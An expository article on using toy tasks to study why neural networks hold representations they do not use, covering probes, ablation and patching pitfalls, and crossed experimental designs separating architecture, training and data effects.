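# Toy tasks for finding out why neural networks hold representations they do not use

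## Representing a variable and using it

A neural network computes its output through intermediate numbers, which often carry information that does not affect the output. Researchers find this information by fitting a simple predictor to the intermediate numbers. They test whether it affects the output by deleting it and checking whether the output changes. It is harder to explain why a network holds information it does not use. The cause could lie in the task, the network's design or its training.

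These causes are very hard to separate in a model of ordinary text, because nobody can list what predicting text requires. This is why researchers are interested in toy tasks, which are small artificial problems such as adding two numbers on a clock face or checking whether brackets balance. Experimenters generate every input by a rule, so they know which variables went into it and which ones determine the answer. They can then keep the task fixed, change the network's design or training, and measure what changes inside the network.

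The difference between holding information and using it matters in practice because people also read the internal numbers of language models to watch for dangerous behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept such readings as an early detector, but not as evidence that the model relies on the information detected.

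### Activations, probes and interventions

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The results are called activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations differ from input to input.

Most language models, and many toy models, are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each position, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to that vector:

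new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a weight for every position available to it (in a language model, itself and the earlier ones) and adds the weighted mixture of their contents to the vector at that position. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at a position into one score, or logit, for each possible next token. Next-token prediction, the usual training objective, adjusts the network's parameters to raise the score of the actual next token at every position of the text. Because layers only add to the stream, a feature that one layer puts there stays until another layer cancels it, whether or not anything still depends on it.

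A probe is a small classifier or regression model that a researcher trains on frozen activations to predict some variable. A linear probe, the most common kind, takes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a constant. If the probe predicts the variable well on fresh inputs, the variable is decodable at that place in the network.

Testing whether anything depends on the variable requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations during a run. Ablation deletes part of the activations, such as one neuron's value or one direction in activation space. To delete a probe's direction w from an activation vector h, one replaces h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, which has no component along w. Patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another; if the answer moves towards the source input's answer, the copied activations matter. Blocking an attention link sets one position's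 attention weight on another to zero. A representation is used if altering it changes the output in the way the variable's meaning predicts, rather than just making the output worse.

### Unneeded, unused and out of reach

An unneeded feature is a variable that at least one optimal solution of the task does not use. Whether a feature is unneeded depends only on the task, so one can establish it before training a network. An unused representation is a variable that can be decoded from a particular trained network, but whose removal or alteration leaves the relevant output unchanged. Information is out of reach when the network stores it and would answer better with it, but cannot use it to answer.

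A network small enough to check by hand keeps these apart. The input is three bits, a, b and c, and the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of a and b is 1. The bit c is irrelevant. The network has three hidden units:

- h₁ = ReLU(a + b)
- h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- h₃ = ReLU(c)

Its output is h₁ − 2h₂ + 0·h₃, and it answers "yes" when the output exceeds 0.5.

| a and b | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer | Output without h₂ | Answer without h₂ |
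|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 | no |
| one is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | yes |
| both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no | 2 | yes |

The unit h₃ equals c, so a probe decodes c perfectly on all eight inputs. But h₃ has an output weight of zero, so deleting it or patching in the opposite value does not change the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, describe the general case, in which the internal state splits into two parts. One part holds a faithful model of the world, and the rest of the network computes only from the other. They add that this is easy to run into in practice, because a linear probe on many activations can pick out some simple fact about the world that the output never depends on.

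The unit h₂ represents the variable "both", since it is on when a and b are both 1. Without h₂, the network answers "yes" whenever at least one input is 1. This is the expected effect of losing "both", so the network uses that variable. But the task can be solved without it. Another network, with the output ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), is also right on every input. Its two hidden units are zero whether a and b are both 0 or both 1, so no probe on those units could recover "both".

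If the task changes so that the answer is "yes" only when exactly one of a and b is 1 and c is also 1, the original network gets two of the eight inputs wrong. The missing information, c, is already in h₃, so giving h₃ an output weight of 1 and raising the threshold to 1.5 would correct both errors. If the design fixes that weight at zero, the network cannot use c. The network itself has not changed, so a probe and an ablation give the same results as before. These two measurements therefore cannot distinguish harmless surplus from information the network needs but fails to use, unless one also knows the task. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a possible example of unused but needed information in language models, whose activations encode the direction of a causal relation that their yes/no answers fail to express.

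A claim that a representation is unused must specify a range of inputs and an output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes both in its definition of the behavioural null-space. For a later computation ψ and a set X of activation vectors, this is the set of changes v for which ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X. A direction in the null-space may no longer belong to it if X is larger or the output is different.

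### What the experimenter knows in advance

The phrase "known ground truth", common in papers on toy tasks, covers different amounts of knowledge. Sometimes the experimenter knows the variables that generated the input. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts shapes in images. They placed the squares and rectangles on a grid themselves, so they knew the position of every shape and the correct count. Sometimes the experimenter also knows which variables are enough to determine the answer, as a and b are above, so every other variable is unneeded. For some tasks, such as modular addition (the clock-face sum), the experimenter can write down a complete correct algorithm.

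None of this shows which algorithm the network learned. Even the three-bit task has two quite different solutions on this page, and a four-row lookup table would be a third. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next tic-tac-toe board perfectly from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say it has a model of the game. They therefore propose two checks before crediting a network with building a representation. If an equally simple probe works on the raw input, the network has added nothing, and c fails this check. If the variable can be read from the output, the task has nearly forced the network to represent it.

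The only way to know the mechanism itself is to build it, which some researchers do by compiling a program directly into a transformer's weights. Such networks are good for testing interpretability tools, but they cannot show what training would have produced.

### How probes mislead

A probe has its own parameters and may learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this concern in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. ELMo was not trained on the random tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which tag each word gets. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, while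 a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes did almost equally well on the real tags, but the larger probe's success is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that their control task is unlike language because it gives "love" the same tag whether it is a noun or a verb, which makes pure memorising the best possible strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random tags fell substantially when the probes worked on a model with random weights, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. The control still catches the most obvious cases, but the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control does not cleanly measure how much a representation contains.

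A probe can also pick up a correlated variable. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) illustrates this with a target T and a nuisance N, both 0 or 1. The scores T and T + 0.5N both separate the classes of T perfectly, since T + 0.5N is 0 or 0.5 when T = 0 and 1 or 1.5 when T = 1, but only T + 0.5N changes with N. Klein also trained probes on the language model Qwen2.5-7B to detect a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service, using reviews where it matched the opinion of the food 90% of the time. When only the opinion of the food changed, the scores of probes statistically tied for best accuracy moved by 54% to 83% of the distance between the two service classes. With uncorrelated training data, the shift for the near-best probes fell to between 2% and 28%. Removing the correlation is easy in a toy task when the experimenter can draw the variables independently. This isn't possible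 when the task itself links them, as it links "both" to the sum a + b.

Probes can also do poorly on a variable that the network uses. Huang and Chang's counting network was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and collects its answer in one extra token. In the middle layers, their linear probes recovered the overall count only poorly from the patches that contained shapes. Yet copying the activations of one such patch from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the last layers, probes on the same patches recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations had no effect. Few attention layers remain by then to carry anything to the answer token, so a probe at one layer may be detecting a by-product of a calculation that has already finished.

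### How interventions mislead

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made deletion a standard way to test probes. Working on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, they fitted a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common class. A probe could tell whether a phrase began at a given word with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Deleting that information from the last layer left word prediction accuracy at 94%, but deleting coarse part-of-speech tags cut it to 62%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was unrelated to how much deletion reduced word prediction accuracy.

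But deleting directions does some harm whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. For coarse tags, random deletion left accuracy at 90%, while deleting the tag directions reduced it to 62%, so most of that drop was due to losing the tags. For grammatical dependency labels, the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7%, but random deletion also reduced it to 12%, so very little of the drop can be attributed to losing the dependency labels. Later work has found whole sets of decodable variables that fail this comparison. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and abstract puzzles, and found that ablating the probes' directions had weak effects or effects comparable to ablating random directions. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*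 (2026) reports near-zero effects for nesting depth in a fully specified task.

Even with that control, an unchanged output doesn't prove that the information went unused, because a second copy may have been enough to produce it. Suppose the invented network has another unit, h₄, identical to h₂ and also with output weight −2. When a and b are both 1, the output is now −2, which is still a "no". Deleting either copy raises it to 0, also a "no", but deleting both raises it to 2 and flips the answer. An experimenter who ablates one unit at a time would therefore call each of them unused. Patching would lead to the opposite conclusion, because copying either unit's value from a run where both inputs are 1 into a run where only a is 1 lowers the output from 1 to −1, which flips the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, for any number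 of carriers from two up, there are cases where patching any one carrier changes the decision but ablating any one does not.

Large models show something similar without exact copies. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one layer of attention heads is ablated, a later layer appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this by subtraction. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up about 0.3. Whether these components were idle before the ablation is disputed, and the answer matters for what counts as use. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they were not idle. They gradually weakened the main signal in four language models that judged statements true or false. For 68 of the 81 downstream directions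 they tested, the contribution to the verdict changed linearly with the strength of the signal, with no sign of a switch. Most of the 68 had been opposing the signal all along, and ablating its source reduced that opposition. On this account, a single ablation understates the source's contribution and makes components that were already active look like idle backups.

The remaining danger is that the intervention creates a state the network never enters by itself. This happens in the table above when h₂ is deleted and both bits are on, because the hidden units are then 2 and 0, a combination no input produces. Grant and colleagues show how hard this is to avoid. Suppose the natural activations for a class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies r√2 from the centre, outside the disc, even though both original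 points are natural. Some of these departures are harmless because they fall in the behavioural null-space. Others break later computations, which makes a variable look important even though the damage is unrelated to its meaning. Others activate a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs and happens to give the expected answer.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested that last possibility in four language models by adding pathways that were inactive on every test prompt. They then used a method that trains a direction until swapping activity along it changes the model's answer. On a pronoun task, where the added pathways drove individual units out of their normal range, 81% to 100% of the method's successes ran mainly through those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range.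 In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement relied on such units when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that carry the genuine signal. Their detector was unreliable when each unit stayed within its usual range but the combination of activities was abnormal, so the low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia do not rule out pathways that produce such combinations.

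## Separating architectural causes from training causes

A probe and an ablation can show that a network holds a variable it does not use, but not why. Attributing the unused variable to some factor means claiming that, if the experimenter had changed only that factor, the variable would have been harder to decode or the output would have depended on it. The factor may belong to the data, the architecture (layer types, connections, width, activation function, weight sharing) or the training regime (objective, optimiser, regularisation, order of training, starting weights).

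A variable's presence and its lack of effect can have different causes. In the three-bit network above, h₃ carries c because of its input weight, and the network does not use c because of h₃'s output weight. An experiment on one of these weights gives no information about the other. Most of the experiments below measure decodability, so they provide evidence about why a variable is present.

The task alone rarely determines whether a network represents inputs it does not use. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived every weight setting that minimises error in a two-layer linear network. The hidden layer can carry irrelevant parts of the input in almost any arrangement, provided the output weights ignore or cancel them. Suppose the correct output is x₁ and x₂ is irrelevant. One network has hidden units x₁ and x₂, with output weights 1 and 0. Another has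 x₁ and a unit that is always zero. Both are exactly right, but the squared weights add up to 3 in the first and 2 in the second, so a training penalty on squared weights favours the second. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions with the smallest total always drop the irrelevant inputs. Both networks have the same data and architecture, so which one is learned depends on the training regime.

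### Designs and controls

The simplest design changes one factor. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, trained the same encoder architecture under six objectives, with three random seeds each. The inputs were small images with a corner patch that randomly took one of two values at each step and determined which action earned a reward. When the objective was to predict the encoder's own next internal state, a linear probe recovered the patch with 51% accuracy, against 50% for chance. Reconstructing the image, or adding a reward signal, raised this to 100%. The architecture was the same under every objective, so it cannot explain the difference. Widening the representation from 16 to 1,024 dimensions raised accuracy from 51% to only 56%, so having too few dimensions doesn't explain it either. Here the network lacks a feature that a controller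 would need, which is the reverse of holding a representation it doesn't use, but the same reasoning applies.

Changing one architectural factor is harder, because any two named architectures differ in many ways. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models of about 300 million parameters on the same text and probed their number vectors for the last digit. The probe succeeded on a transformer but stayed at chance on an LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running memory. That comparison doesn't show which differences mattered. But when they gave the LSTM residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the digits became easier to separate, so the absence of these connections was at least part of the reason for the LSTM's failure.

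A result from varying one factor may hold only for the settings the experimenter kept fixed. A crossed design checks this by combining every version of one factor with every version of another. Fu and colleagues crossed three architectures with two optimisers, AdamW and Muon. Two of the architectures, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, are recurrent networks, which pass a running state along the text. The scores below are for the last digit, rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 100.

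| Architecture | AdamW | Muon | Effect of switching to Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1 | 85.4 | +13.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7 | 77.8 | +8.1 |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1 | 76.7 | −3.4 |

The last digit is easier to decode from the transformer when it is trained with Muon. For Mamba-2 the difference is small and in the opposite direction, so testing only the transformer would have wrongly suggested that Muon has this effect in general.

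Probing the untrained network also helps avoid crediting training with something that was there from the start. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images whose shape, texture and colour varied independently. A linear probe could decode all three above chance from the upper layers of two image networks with random weights. Training a network to classify one of the features made that feature more decodable, unless it was already at the maximum, and made the others less decodable, though still above chance. Without the untrained baseline, an experimenter could find texture in a shape classifier and conclude that training had put it there, when training had made it less decodable.

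An untrained network can produce much of the result seen in a trained one. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) examines networks that classify nuclear decays from detector data. In all 16 combinations of architecture and task, the gain from probing an untrained encoder over guessing the most common class was larger than the further gain from training. For language models, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which re-describe activations as combinations of a few features. In many settings, the features scored about as well for interpretability on random transformers as on trained ones. An untrained baseline does not isolate the effect of architecture, because random activations also depend on the input and on how the experimenter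 drew the weights. It is therefore useful to probe the raw input as well.

Repeating the experiment over several seeds guards against accidents of the starting weights and the order of the data. One of Pendharkar's objectives had a mean probe accuracy of 67% on features the agent could control, but one seed reached 100% while the others stayed near chance, so the mean should not be read as partial retention. It also matters what one compares across seeds. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that an algorithm can recur while the components that implement it change. A variable may therefore be present in every run even if different neurons encode it.

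The last control is to compare only networks that solve the task equally well, since a poorly trained network may lack a variable because it has learned little. Networks matched on performance can still differ in the ways of interest here. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that on financial time series the choice of optimiser determines which function a network learns, even when test losses are statistically indistinguishable. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, applied a very strict version of this control. They drew weights at random until a network classified every training image correctly, then compared such networks with ones that gradient descent had trained to the same perfect score. Because the sampled networks were never trained, an effect that appears in both groups can come from the architecture alone, while one that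 appears only in the trained group needs the optimiser. The number of draws required grows exponentially with the number of training examples, so they could use only very small training sets. They measured accuracy on new images, and nobody seems to have used the method to study unused representations.

### A worked example: tense in sentence encoders

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, report enough measurements to work through a crossed design by hand. They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a large dataset they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 pairs for training. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it cannot help to choose between the three answers, and it is an unneeded feature. (Their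 automatic tense labels agreed with the labels of an existing benchmark 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably slipped through. Their later experiments on artificial strings avoid this problem.)

They then froze each encoder and trained a probe with one hidden layer to tell past from present in other sentences. The CBOW encoder adds up the vectors of a sentence's words and ignores their order. The BiLSTM-average encoder runs an LSTM over the sentence in both directions and averages its states. In each case the word vectors started either from GloVe vectors, pretrained on other text, or from random numbers, and training on inference then adjusted them. The table gives probe accuracy for tense in per cent, and differences in percentage points.

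| Encoder | Pretrained vectors | Random vectors | Effect of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 82.20 | 61.37 | 20.83 |
| BiLSTM-average | 82.79 | 63.07 | 19.72 |
| Effect of using the BiLSTM | 0.59 | 1.70 | |

The average effect of pretraining is (20.83 + 19.72) / 2, or 20.3 points. The average effect of architecture is (0.59 + 1.70) / 2, or 1.1 points. The interaction is the difference between the two pretraining effects, 19.72 − 20.83 = −1.11, so pretraining adds 1.1 points less to the BiLSTM than to CBOW. The pretrained encoders beat chance by about 32 points, and about 20 of those points disappear without the pretrained vectors.

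Ravichander and colleagues also trained the same networks on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, in which tense varies. Probe accuracy differed between the two training sets by at most 0.7 points in any of the four cells, so holding tense constant during training had almost no effect on how well the probe could decode it.

The experiment does not meet all the controls above. It has no repeat runs or error bars, so the two effects of about one point could be noise. The four networks also differ in how well they do inference: CBOW scored 60.3% with pretrained vectors and 53.3% with random ones, and the BiLSTM scored 65.1% and 60.9%. The encoders with random vectors probably don't hold less about tense just because they learned less about everything. CBOW with pretrained vectors and the BiLSTM with random ones are almost equal at inference, yet tense is 19 points more decodable from CBOW.

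The small effect of architecture is specific to this pair of encoders. A BiLSTM that keeps only its last state scored 78.44% with pretrained vectors, 3.8 points below CBOW, and 62.88% with random ones, 1.5 points above CBOW. The interaction between architecture and pretraining therefore grows to −5.3 points. The size of the pretraining effect is likewise specific to tense. For subject number (singular or plural), in networks trained only on singular subjects, the effect is 8.7 points for CBOW and 9.7 for the BiLSTM-average.

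The encoders with random vectors still beat chance by 11 to 13 points, and the table does not show why, because it includes no untrained encoder. Training on inference may have added information about tense, but the probe may also have detected words such as "yesterday", which have distinct vectors even before training.

All these figures measure how well tense can be decoded. Nobody deleted tense from these encoders, so the figures do not show whether the networks use it. The task can be solved without tense, but a network trained only on past-tense sentences has had no chance to learn to ignore a change of tense, so its answers might well shift if an experimenter altered the tense direction.

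### Factors that are hard to classify

Several factors seem to belong to both architecture and training. A workable rule is to classify a factor by what the experimenter changes, and to consider separately how it produces its effect.

Weight sharing is a good test of the rule because it is part of the architecture but spreads features only through the gradient. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so when the loss at one position changes the weights, it changes the computation at every other position too. A feature that helps at position 20 can therefore appear at position 5, where it isn't needed. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) removes this effect by giving early and late positions separate weights. The paper calls this untied training, but under the rule it is a change of architecture.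 The paper's other ablation, myopic training, blocks gradients between positions without changing the architecture, so it is a change of training regime.

Width is another architectural property that can act through training. When Peleg and Hein widened their networks, the trained ones became more accurate on new images while the randomly sampled ones barely changed, so the benefit required gradient descent. Extra layers made the sampled networks less accurate and either hurt the trained ones or left them no better, which suggests that the architecture itself was the cause.

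Starting weights belong to the training regime, since one architecture can start from many different weights. In the tense example, though, the starting weights came from an earlier round of training on other text, and the 20 points come from that text and the objective used in that round. Even with random starting weights, a poor choice of scale can make an effect of training look like an effect of architecture. Chiang and colleagues had argued from the same kind of sampling that gradient descent contributes little to accuracy on new data. Using Chiang and colleagues' starting weights and 16 training images, Peleg and Hein found 83.6% accuracy for trained networks and 82.8% for sampled ones. But those starting weights were so large that training stalled early. With a standard scale, the trained networks reached 96.3%, while the sampled ones stayed about the same.

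The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, is neither part of the network nor part of its training. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on addition with a tokeniser that makes each number up to 999 a single token. With operands of up to nine digits, each output token is the sum of two input tokens and a possible carry, modulo 1,000. The number vectors then supported near-perfect probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. With operands and sums that fit in one token, no such wrap-around occurs, and the probes stayed near chance. The split into tokens changes which variables the task needs, so the tokeniser belongs with the data. (The comparison isn't a pure test of it, because the length of the numbers changed as well.)

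Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the functions an architecture can express are a poor guide to what it will learn, because the optimiser, which is part of the training regime, affects which of them training can reach. They trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset in turn. From identical starting weights, the optimiser Shampoo produced a hidden representation that occupied fewer dimensions than those from two other optimisers. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that the order of learning also matters, because networks tend to represent the features they learn earlier more strongly than those they learn later.

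### The objection that the causes are inseparable

If architecture acts through the gradient, and the optimiser's effect depends on the architecture, it may make no sense to ask which of them is responsible. The best case for this view is *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which compares two kinds of linear network. In a fully connected network, every unit has its own weight for every input, while a convolutional network slides a single set of weights along the input. Both can express every linear function of the input and nothing else, but when both separate the same two classes perfectly, gradient descent leads them to different solutions. The fully connected network approaches the separator with the smallest sum of squared weights for a given margin, whatever its depth. The convolutional network tends towards separators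 with few frequency components, and this tendency grows stronger with depth.

The difference between the architectures is visible with only two inputs, where the frequency components of the weights are their sum and their difference, up to a constant. If the only training example is (2, 1), with a positive label, the weights of the fully connected network approach the direction (2, 1). Those of a two-layer convolutional network approach (1, 1), which has no difference component. Only the fully connected network's output therefore depends on the difference between the inputs. The architecture produced this contrast, but only because the networks were trained by gradient descent, so there seems to be no meaningful way to say how much each contributed.

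This objection seems right about shares. A statement such as "the surplus is 70% architectural" has no clear meaning when the factors interact. But the objection does not apply to the claim that, under gradient descent, replacing one architecture with the other changes what the network computes. A crossed design tests such claims and measures how strongly the two factors depend on each other. In the optimiser table, switching to Muon adds 6.0 points on average but has the opposite effect for Mamba-2, so the three effects have to be reported separately. In the tense table, the interaction is 1.1 points and the pretraining effect is 20.3, so one can state the pretraining effect without specifying which of the two encoders was used.

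Experimenters therefore need to measure how far architectural and training causes separate in each case, and the result applies only to the versions of architecture and training that they crossed. The result can also depend on the scale of measurement. Colour was already perfectly decodable from one layer of Hermann and Lampinen's untrained network, so training could not have raised its score there. In a table crossing architecture with training, training would appear to help only the architectures that started lower, an interaction caused by the 100% limit on accuracy.

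## Planted features: what a network keeps that its task does not need

An experimenter can learn what a network does with unneeded information by building some into the inputs. A planted feature is a property of artificial inputs, and the experimenter chooses how it relates to the correct answer. It can determine the answer, predict it some of the time or be unrelated to it. Probing the network before and after training then shows whether training added the feature, kept it or removed it.

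### Shape, texture and colour

Hermann and Lampinen built two sets of images for this purpose. In the Navon set, each image shows a large letter made of small copies of a different letter, such as an H made of Ts. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. There are 650 ordered pairs of different letters, and five randomly rotated versions of each give 3,250 images. Each image in the Trifeature set shows one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random place and angle. The set has 100 versions of each combination, for a total of 100,000 images.

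They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify one feature, the target. AlexNet passes an image through convolutional layers and then fully connected ones, while ResNet-50 is much deeper and has residual connections. The other features varied independently of the target, so the task did not require them. The features were also independent in the images used to train the probes, so a probe for shape could not succeed by detecting colour, the error that Klein's restaurant reviews illustrate.

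The networks held much of this information before training. A probe on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights identified either Navon letter with more than 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 4.3%. For an untrained ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25%. For the Trifeature images, colour was the easiest feature to decode in both networks, followed by shape and then texture. Accuracy declined across AlexNet's fully connected layers, which Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed to 95 units for Navon and 29 for Trifeature.

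Training had not begun, so all this comes from the architecture, the starting weights and the images. Even a random filter responds differently to red and blue, and later layers pass on some of that difference.

Training, as described earlier, made the target easier to decode and the other features harder, though not impossible. What remains to explain is why it did not remove them completely. In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues analysed, a penalty on squared weights favours solutions that drop irrelevant inputs entirely. Hermann and Lampinen's networks had a small penalty of this kind, but they were deep and nonlinear, and training ended after 90 passes through the data, so nothing guaranteed that they would reach such a solution. (Whether training generally compresses away irrelevant information is the subject of a separate dispute, over the "information bottleneck".)

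The image experiments measured only decodability. Hermann and Lampinen did not delete the remaining colour or texture, so it is unknown whether the trained networks' answers depended on it.

### Two features that give the same answer

In another series, two features always went together. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. Either feature was enough to classify the image, so the network needed only one of them. After training, colour was much easier to decode than shape in both architectures, and shape was much easier to decode than texture. In AlexNet, shape paired with colour was harder to decode from two of the three layers after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

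A plausible explanation is that the first feature to become useful uses up the training signal. With the usual classification loss, the signal reaching the correct class's score is proportional to 1 minus the probability the network gives that class. If the output layer can read colour almost from the start, the network soon gives the correct class a probability of, say, 0.99. The signal is then 1% of its maximum, which leaves little to strengthen the network's representation of shape.

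This would explain why the winner was always the feature that had been easier to decode from the untrained network. The evidence for the link is thin, though: two matching rankings of three features. Colour can be read from a single pixel, while shape requires comparing distant parts of the image, so colour's simplicity might explain both why it wins and why it can be decoded before training. Testing this would require making the harder feature easier to decode before training starts.

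Hermann and Lampinen also used data in which one feature determined the label and a second only correlated with it. The probability that a shape, such as a triangle, had the colour paired with it ranged from 0.1, which means no relation when there are ten colours, to 0.9. Until the correlation was very high, the second feature either stayed as decodable as it was before training or became less decodable by a roughly constant amount. It became slightly more decodable than before training only at 0.9. Because the architecture and training regime were fixed, these are effects of the data.

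### An easy feature that crowds out a reliable one

Real data often contain a simple feature that usually predicts the label and a complicated one that predicts it more often. Hermann and Lampinen reproduced this with strings of 32 bits. The first 16 bits carried an easy feature, which a weighted sum of the inputs can recover. The other 16 carried a hard feature, whether exactly one of two bits was on, which no weighted sum can recover. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. They varied how often the easy feature matched it, from 50%, which is no better than chance, to 100%. They trained an MLP with four hidden layers on 256 examples.

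Suppose the easy feature is right 80% of the time and the hard one 90%. When they disagree, the odds that the hard one is right are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or 9 to 4. The most accurate rule is therefore to follow the hard feature, so the network doesn't need the easy one for accuracy. The easy feature is still useful for confidence, because the hard feature is right 97% of the time when the two agree and 69% when they don't, and getting these probabilities right lowers the training loss. Whether a feature is unneeded can therefore depend on whether we score the network by its answers or by its training loss.

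The trained networks did not always rely on the more accurate feature. Hermann and Lampinen tested which feature the outputs depended on by using strings in which the other feature carried no information. When the easy feature was a poor predictor, the networks relied on the hard one. But when the easy feature was 80% accurate, they already relied more on it, even though the hard one was 90% accurate. Only the data changed between these conditions, so the data caused the switch, at least for this architecture and training regime.

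The easy feature could be decoded fairly well from the last hidden layer even when the task did not need it. The hard feature could be decoded only when the network relied on it, and a nonlinear probe trained on 2,048 examples did little better than a linear one. Yet single input bits could still be decoded with about 80% accuracy, even when they came from the half of the string whose feature was not needed. The network had kept the input bits needed to compute the hard feature without combining them. This suggests that an unneeded feature can remain by default if it is nearly readable from the input, while one that takes several steps to compute appears only if something in training rewards it.

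The order of learning is consistent with this. In runs where the easy feature predicted the correct label 65% of the time, a probe could decode that feature with about 75% accuracy before training, while the hard one was at chance. The network learned to use the easy feature first. As it learned the hard one, it relied less on the easy feature, which also became less decodable, though neither measure fell to chance.

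Shah and colleagues (2020) produced a more extreme case, which *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes. They joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car for one class, and a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck for the other. Either half was enough to determine the label, but the trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their predictions. Larger networks, regularisation and ensembles did not change this, although the 2026 paper reports that an analysis of the networks' spectral dynamics can find networks that do respond to the photograph.

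#### More data

A training set of 256 examples is small, and the size may matter a great deal. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. A solution costs L bits to describe, plus E wasted bits for every label it predicts imperfectly. With N examples the total is

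cost = L + N × E

A simple solution has a small L and a large E, so it is cheaper when N is small. The harder, more accurate solution becomes cheaper once N exceeds

(L of the hard solution − L of the easy one) / (E of the easy solution − E of the hard one)

For the 32-bit strings, the formula says that predicting the label takes 0.72 bits per example from a feature that is right 80% of the time and 0.47 bits from one that is right 90% of the time. Over 256 examples, the more reliable feature therefore takes about 65 fewer bits. If the exclusive-or takes more than 65 extra bits to describe, a network of this kind that relied on only one feature would use the easy one. With ten times the data, the limit would be about 650 bits.

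Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was below or above 5, and the digit's colour was an easier but less reliable clue than its shape. They measured how much a network relied on a feature by shuffling that feature across the test images and recording the loss of accuracy. With more training data, networks moved from colour to shape. When the images had watermarks that were harder to learn but more reliable than the shape, the networks later moved on to those. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks changed over gradually, while the theory has a sudden switch.

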